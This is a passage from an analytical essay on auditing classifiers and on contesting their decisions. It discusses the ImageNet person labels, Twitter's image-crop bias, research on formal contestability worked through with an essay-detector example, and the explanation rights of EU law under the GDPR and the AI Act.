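Researchers are beginning to use SAEs in this kind of work, mostly on models that nobody has deployed. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used one to automatically identify misleading concepts in a chest X-ray classifier, then trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. Its accuracy on the group of images where it had done worst rose to the maximum possible. However, they had deliberately confounded the training data, so this result is closer to those on planted shortcuts than to the discovery of faults that arose unintentionally. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, showed that as few as ten latents could preserve up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks.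 That would shorten an audit, but they aimed to describe the model, not to look for faults.

Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SAEs to classifiers fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes. Such classifiers are usually smaller than the language models on which researchers developed SAEs. The method produced meaningful explanations of the concepts involved, but Breuer and colleagues also identify serious obstacles that they say must be solved before the method is practical. A list of these concepts would help someone whose post a hate-speech classifier has removed, but they would still need evidence that one of the concepts decided the case.

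### The ImageNet person labels

In two well-known public disputes, the critics did not examine the inside of a network. One concerned ImageNet, an image dataset that took its labels from WordNet, a database of English words. The full collection included 2,832 categories of people. In September 2019, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay criticising these categories. Many were insults, and others, such as moral judgements, described things that no photograph can show. Paglen's project ImageNet Roulette let people upload photographs of themselves to a classifier trained on the categories. Some people received racist or demeaning labels, and their screenshots spread widely.

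That month, ImageNet's creators announced the results of their own review. They had marked 1,593 of the categories as offensive or potentially offensive, and planned to remove them along with about 600,000 images. They judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories described something visible enough for people to label reliably.

Reading the labels was the right method because the fault lay in them. Datasets are often too large to check by hand for wrong labels or dehumanising images (Ciston, 2025), but a person can check a list of a few thousand words. Studying the network's units would have taken longer, and changing the network would not have made the insults legitimate categories.

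Removing labels does not remove learned categories, though. The standard version of ImageNet, on which most classifiers train, has 1,000 labels, and only three are kinds of people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. The ResNet-50 that Dreyer and colleagues examined was trained on that version but still had units for dark-skinned people, Indian people and women in hijabs. Critics could not have found these categories by reading its labels.

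### Twitter's image crop

From 2018, Twitter used a neural network to decide which part of a large picture to show in a preview. The network scored each point by how likely people were to look there, so it was not strictly a classifier, but in effect it sorted faces into those shown and those cut. In September 2020, users began posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. In many of these informal tests, including a famous one with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, the preview showed the white face.

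A few striking examples could not show how often this happened, especially since people were more likely to share crops that looked biased. Twitter's researchers therefore tested many pairs of photographs and published the results in May 2021. They found an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. The bias was in the direction the public had identified, but the average effect was smaller than the examples suggested.

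The researchers also pointed to a flaw in the system's design, which always centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.49, the first would appear every time, so a tiny difference in scores could exclude a face from the preview entirely. Twitter began showing most pictures in full and let the person posting choose the crop. This change did not require anyone to identify the feature that favoured some faces over others.

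### Which route found the problem

The table covers the main cases with an identifiable first step.

| Case | Status of the system | First evidence of a problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | research copies of published models | accuracy at new hospitals | call for better records of how images were made |
| recorded race | research models | accuracy at predicting race | basis still partly unexplained |
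| skin lesions | two public apps, three academic or competition models | accuracy on new data, then altered images | advice to users and regulators |
| melanoma and red skin | research model | search of units for known faults | retraining reduced the faults |
| people and oxen | public research model | units that matched no listed phrase | wider audit of 26 labels |
| text on X-rays | publicly shared models | attention of one head | no specific effect on diagnoses |
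| ImageNet person labels | public dataset | reading the labels | 1,593 marked for removal |
| Twitter's crop | deployed product | tests by users | withdrawn |

In three of the eight cases, the first evidence came from inside a network. One of these searches used a list of faults others had already found, and another found a head with no demonstrated influence on the diagnosis. Only the study of oxen both discovered something not on its list and showed that it could affect the output. Problems with the systems the public could use, Twitter's crop and the two skin apps, were first found by testing their output on pictures.

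This partly reflects who has access. Twitter's users could post pictures but not inspect the network. Even professional auditors depend on developers to share the weights, and a company that inspects its own model may never publish what it finds. The count is therefore better evidence of which methods outsiders can use than of which would work best with full access.

Testing from outside showed that the COVID-19 networks failed at new hospitals, but not what developers needed to fix. Heatmaps, generated images and edits narrowed the problem to letters and positioning. In the ImageNet and Twitter disputes, the owners could fix the problem without this step by deleting the labels or no longer cropping. A hospital that wants to keep using a classifier does not have such a simple fix.

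The eight published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to write up an audit that finds a striking fault, and a complaint becomes a public dispute only if it attracts attention. Nobody has counted the audits that examined a classifier's internals and found nothing, or the users who thought they noticed a pattern and were wrong. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give two teams the same set of deployed classifiers, let one team see only the outputs and the other see the weights as well, and publish every result, including the failures.

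## What a person needs in order to contest a classification

A patient who learns that a skin app responds to pink light still has to persuade someone that it misjudged her mole. The evidence she needs depends on whether she disputes the result for one photograph, the learned category behind it, or the list of labels the app can choose from.

If a cheating detector flags a student's essay as "AI-written", she could object in the same three ways. She could argue that she wrote the essay, that the detector wrongly treats plain, evenly paced prose as machine-made, or that neither label fits an essay she wrote and then corrected with a grammar program. Critics of ImageNet's person categories objected to the labels, while Twitter's users objected to a pattern in the results.

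Contesting a result differs from seeking recourse, which means accepting the result as correct and asking what to change to get a better one next time. A rejected job applicant, for example, might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. Recourse makes little sense for a student falsely accused of cheating. Advice to vary her sentences next time would not clear her, and it would be more useful to someone who had cheated.

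### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give contestability a formal definition. They start from what the decision maker wants to know but cannot observe, such as whether a student cheated. Let $y$ be 1 if she did and 0 if she didn't. The correct decision, the justified decision and the actual decision are then

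$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[P(Y=1 \mid X=x) > \tau\big], \qquad \hat d(\tilde x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here $x$ stands for the essay's true measured properties, $\tilde x$ for the properties on record and $\hat p$ for the detector's estimate. The threshold $\tau$ expresses how much risk of a false accusation the school accepts. A decision is normatively correct if it matches $d^*$ and epistemically correct if it matches $d(x)$.

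Suppose a school flags an essay only if it is at least 90% likely to be machine-written, and its detector gives an honest student's essay 0.94. The flag is normatively incorrect because she did not cheat. Whether it is also epistemically incorrect depends on how many essays with the same measured properties are machine-written. If 85% are, the flag is epistemically incorrect too, because the school has broken its own rule. If 93% are, the school has followed its rule, but it will still wrongly accuse the students who wrote the other 7%.

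These definitions hold the school to its own principles. A student might also argue that schools should permit AI, or that a threshold of 0.9 is too low, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation instead of in court, where an appeal to the school's own rules should carry weight. They distinguish four claims that a student might establish, from strongest to weakest:

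| Level | What the student shows | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| normative contestability | she did not cheat | facts the detector never considered |
| epistemic contestability | her essay's properties do not justify the flag | wrong input data, disagreement among equally good models |
| somewhere contestability | the detector decides wrongly on some similar essay | counterfactuals or Anchors, with a sound rule of thumb |
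| somewhere inaccuracy | the detector's probability is off for some similar essay | LIME, with a sound rule of thumb |

### Why an error nearby is not enough

The last two rows concern popular explanation methods that need access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Selbst and Barocas argued that people could use such explanations by comparing them with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the intuition is right and examine what a conflict between it and the explanation would prove.

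A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the student learns that two extra commas would have cleared her. She reasonably believes that two nearly identical essays deserve the same decision, so the detector must be wrong about one of them, but that could be the version with the commas. If the true probability is 0.95 for both, and the detector's threshold falls between the 0.91 it gives hers and the 0.89 it gives the other, its mistake is clearing the version with the commas.

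LIME fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on variations of the essay. Suppose it shows that spelling mistakes raise the probability of AI authorship, and the student is right that such mistakes point to a human author. If the linear model fits closely enough, the detector must give a wrong probability for the essay or one of its variations. But the detector might only have given 0.96 where 0.94 was correct, which would not change a decision made at a threshold of 0.9.

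Anchors are rules that almost guarantee a decision for similar inputs. One might be that the detector flags 95% of essays with very even sentence lengths. The student may believe that a detailed reference to a class discussion is enough to clear an essay. If she is right, and more than 5% of the variations on her essay have both features, the detector must wrongly flag at least one of them, though again it may not be hers.

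Most models make some errors, so a school could accept all three points and still uphold the flag. Rules of thumb also have exceptions. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are otherwise alike, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the loan.

### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and other choices would have produced other models with similar accuracy. If the school trained 100 detectors in this way and 30 cleared the essay, the chance that a randomly chosen detector is wrong about it is at least 30%:

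$$P(\hat d \neq d) \;\ge\; \min\{P(\hat d = 1),\ P(\hat d = 0)\}$$

Suppose 100 classifiers that differ only in their random seed judge the same essay, and 70 flag it while 30 clear it. Whichever decision is justified, at least 30 of the classifiers, the smaller group, are wrong. An accusation that depended this much on a random seed would be hard to defend.

But the bound can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a flag is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement is better evidence that the school lacks the certainty its threshold requires. Agreement is not reassuring if the models share a fault. Networks trained on the same COVID-19 X-rays could all have learned to rely on the letters in the corner of the image, and would then have agreed about many patients for the same bad reason.

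A student has a more direct case if the input data was wrong. For example, the school's system may have attached another student's file, or pasted a machine-written sample from the assignment sheet into her text. If she can prove this, and the detector gives the corrected text a score of 0.4, the school can't keep the flag without doubting its own detector. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend telling people what data a system holds about them and letting them run it on a limited number of alternative inputs. Someone who corrects a misdetected concept in a concept bottleneck model makes a similar claim.

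An ordinary image classifier takes pixels as input, so a person has fewer recorded facts to correct. A patient could still show that the clinic used the wrong photograph, or perhaps that a photograph taken in neutral light gets a different label.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model didn't take into account. The student could produce drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. If the detector's probabilities are accurate, a score of 0.94 means the odds that she cheated are about 15.7 to 1. Suppose a version history like hers is 20 times as common among honest students as among cheats, whatever the essay's measured properties. The odds would then fall to 0.78 to 1, a probability of 0.44. Even a history only twice as common among honest students would bring the probability below 0.9.

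To support this, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that optimal decisions based on more evidence produce no more normatively incorrect results on average. If all mistakes count equally, this holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a school with a threshold of 0.9 flags 200 essays, each with a 91% chance of being machine-written. Version histories then divide them into 100 with a 97% chance and 100 with an 85% chance, so the school now flags only the first group. False accusations fall from 18 to 3, but the school also clears 85 cheats, and total mistakes rise from 18 to 88. The theorem holds if each mistake has the weight that the threshold implies. At 0.9, one false accusation counts as much as nine missed cheats, so the weighted total falls from 162 to 112. This weighted version still favours hearing the student out, because the school chose its threshold to limit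 false accusations.

The school has no model of how much a version history should count, so the student has to argue the point. She may also have nothing to show, for example if she wrote the essay in one sitting and kept no notes. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they assume both sides want the right answer, and that many real disputes are adversarial.

### Asking the model more than one question

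Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, start from the adversarial case, where an institution may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes and can choose which explanation to give. They count a decision as contestable if the person affected has enough information to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, an error on a nearly identical essay might be useful after all, since it could justify having someone read both essays.

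An automated system rejected Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after a personality test. To contest the rejection, he had to show that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He also had to show that his illness explained the score and was irrelevant to the job. Good reports from earlier employers supported his claim that it was irrelevant.

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. A system might also have interviewed Behm if he'd had a doctorate, but knowing that wouldn't help him make a complaint. The most useful counterfactuals for recourse are about things people can change, but discrimination often shows up in counterfactuals about traits they can't, such as race or age. Checking these traits one at a time may miss the problem. Changing only a rejected applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, even though the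 system would have interviewed them if they were a white man. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to ask the model their own questions repeatedly. This would make it harder for an institution to give only the explanation that suits it, and would let people use what they know about themselves. In one of their examples, a system predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron, but this man has thalassaemia, which usually causes too much iron in the body. If he learns that the system rated him high-risk because of his diet, he can explain why the pattern does not fit him.

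The number of queries has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private data. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, and admit that this would be expensive. Some errors are easier to find without queries. If a bank has recorded a customer's debts incorrectly, showing her the record is simpler than relying on her to find a counterfactual that reveals the mistake.

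Changing one attribute at a time is harder with image classifiers, because a photograph has no separate entry for skin colour as an application form does for age. The auditors of the skin-lesion apps could not tell whether their generator had changed skin tone or lighting, so a patient with only a few queries would struggle to find out whether lighter skin would have changed her result. She could more easily cover the ruler beside the mole to test whether it affected the result.

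### Whether findings inside the network do better

Freiesleben and colleagues did not analyse mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts. They believe their main claim would hold there too but offer no proof, so any answer for this field has to be inferred from their argument and from experiments on features and circuits.

An internal finding can at least be about the student's own essay, so it avoids the objection that LIME and counterfactuals describe essays resembling hers. Suppose the detector computes its probability from a total score, as a logistic regression does. Her essay's probability of 0.94 corresponds to a score of 2.75, and the threshold of 0.9 to a score of 2.20. Patching on her essay shows that one latent, which responds to a heading the school required, contributes 0.8 to the score. Without that contribution, the score is 1.95 and the probability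 0.88, so the detector would not have flagged her.

The finding still does not show that the flag was unjustified. It explains why the network produced a label, but a network can be right for a bad reason, as when it relies on the letters on an X-ray of a patient who has COVID-19. The student would also need to show that the heading carries no information about who wrote the essay, which seems easy here because everyone had to use it. Even then, 0.88 is only this detector's output with one part disabled. A detector trained without the heading might rely more on other properties and flag her anyway. The finding would therefore strongly support a review but only weakly support declaring her innocent.

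The conclusion changes if a rule forbids using a feature at all. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant who would have been interviewed if he had been white has grounds to contest the decision, even if race was not the main reason for it. Proof that a latent for skin colour changed the label could also give a person grounds to contest a classification. The wrong would be the classifier's dependence on that feature, so the person would not have to show that the prediction was inaccurate.

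The school could answer either argument with technical objections that apply to any internal finding: another dictionary has no such latent, the latent's name does not fit, or disabling the latent also disturbed overlapping features. A student without access to the weights could not answer these objections. Covering up or deleting the suspect part of the input is a cruder test, but she could do it herself and a teacher could understand it.

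Internal features may be more useful for finding groups of people whom a classifier misjudges. If the detector is epistemically correct, every flagged essay has more than a 90% chance of being machine-written, so fewer than 10% of the flagged essays in any group with shared properties should be honest work. Suppose 50 flagged essays strongly activate the same latent, and a review of all 50 finds that honest students wrote 20 of them. Under the school's threshold, we would expect fewer than five. The finding would show that the detector is unreliable for such essays and give the school reason to reopen every case, though it would not clear any individual student. The review would have to cover all 50 essays because honest students are more likely to appeal, so reviewing only the appeals would overstate the error rate.

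### Categories that people cannot recognise

The students in that group would not know they had anything in common. Wachter, a legal scholar, examines this problem in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). Anti-discrimination law mostly protects groups that society already recognises, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity or religion. Algorithms also group people as dog owners or sad teenagers, or by signals with no everyday name, such as how fast they scroll. Some of these groups stand in for protected ones, so the law on indirect discrimination may apply. Wachter focuses on the rest, which she finds are not protected by North American and European law.

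Wachter argues that groups formed by algorithms can act like traits a person is born with. People cannot leave a group if they do not know that it exists, what defines it or whether it will be the same next month. She lists five sources of this artificial immutability: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept. The last makes collective action difficult. Women who suspect a hiring system of bias can compare their results, but people whose essays activate the same latent have no way to find one another.

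Wachter's theory ties legal protection to harm, in particular to whether a grouping limits people's autonomy and keeps them from important goals. This partly answers the objection that every classifier sorts people into groups and the law cannot protect them all. The theory would more readily cover a detector that decides who passes a course than one that chooses which advertisement to show.

Interpretability could reduce the opacity she describes by giving people a name for the group, or a set of typical examples, to dispute. It would help less with instability, because latents can differ from one autoencoder to the next. A regulator would do better to define the group as the inputs that the classifier treats similarly, and to check the error rate on those inputs.

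### Who decides the labels

Inspecting a classifier cannot settle a dispute about whether its label is right. Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and developers usually train on the majority's answer. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) propose choosing explicitly whose answers count. Their model predicts how each annotator would label a new comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, for example that half its members are women, and the model selects annotators who match and combines their predicted labels.

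Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a group that a certain kind of comment often targets. Three in four of them would call one such comment toxic, as would one in four of the other annotators. Overall, 35% would call it toxic, so the majority label is "not toxic". A jury of 12 with eight members from the targeted group would be expected to call it toxic by seven votes to five. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the classifications.

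Someone whose comment a platform has removed could then dispute the choice of who sits on the jury, because that choice is stated. Under a majority vote, it is hidden in the recruitment of annotators. The jurors' votes are still predictions, however, and the model may predict them wrongly. The operator also chooses the jury, and the only labels are still "toxic" and "not toxic", so a different jury would not help someone who thinks the platform needs a separate label for reclaimed slurs.

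With racial categories, the dispute is about whether to use the labels at all. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue that a system that ignores race cannot measure racial inequality, while one that records it may reinforce categories they regard as a system of unequal status. They suggest using unsupervised learning to detect patterns of segregation in the data and basing fairness measures on those patterns instead of racial labels. But groups found this way may have no familiar name, which would expose their members to the problem Wachter describes.

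Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to treating race as a fixed attribute of a person. How people identify themselves can differ from how others see them, and the appropriate measure depends on the question. For example, self-reported race suits a study of patients' experiences, while a study of how guards treat people on camera would need data on the race the guards perceive. The finding that networks can predict self-reported race from X-rays does not establish how well they would predict the race a doctor perceives. An affected person could accept such a classifier's accuracy and still object that it predicts the wrong measure of race.

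### Legal rights in the European Union

EU law deals mainly with decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law must contain suitable safeguards.

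A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Similar reasoning might apply to a school that nearly always follows its detector, though the case concerned credit.

The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. People must be told, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but telling the person how far different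 data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already cover the evidence they recommend. They connect the right to express a point of view with overruling evidence, and the right to an explanation with test queries and information about disagreement among models. The first connection is close to the GDPR's text, but the second goes further, since the Court did not require test queries or information about disagreement. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation when separate changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

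The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even if a person makes the final decision. *Article 86*, in the amended text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including certain uses in education and employment, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. The list includes detectors that monitor students during tests, but may not include those that screen essays written at home. AI in medical devices generally falls under a different annex, so a patient who gets a wrong result from a skin-cancer classifier would usually have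 no claim under Article 86.

It is not entirely clear when this right began to apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Formally, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. However, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

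Another amended provision creates a larger gap. For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds suppliers and users only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Read literally, this would let a private school refuse to explain a detector it uses in December 2026. A court might read the provisions differently, but Article 86 is not yet a reliable basis for demanding an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, though the article itself does not set that standard.

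None of these provisions mentions a network's features, latents or circuits, or gives an individual access to them. An internal feature could still matter to an explanation of the principles actually applied, if the company knows that the feature decided the case. But the Court requires explanations to be intelligible, so a list of active latents would probably fail for the same reason as a formula. The Court indicated that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to overturn a decision.

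Regulators have more power to examine how a system works. Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It mainly supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Its powers could therefore cover a social network's hate-speech classifier, but probably not a school's own essay detector.
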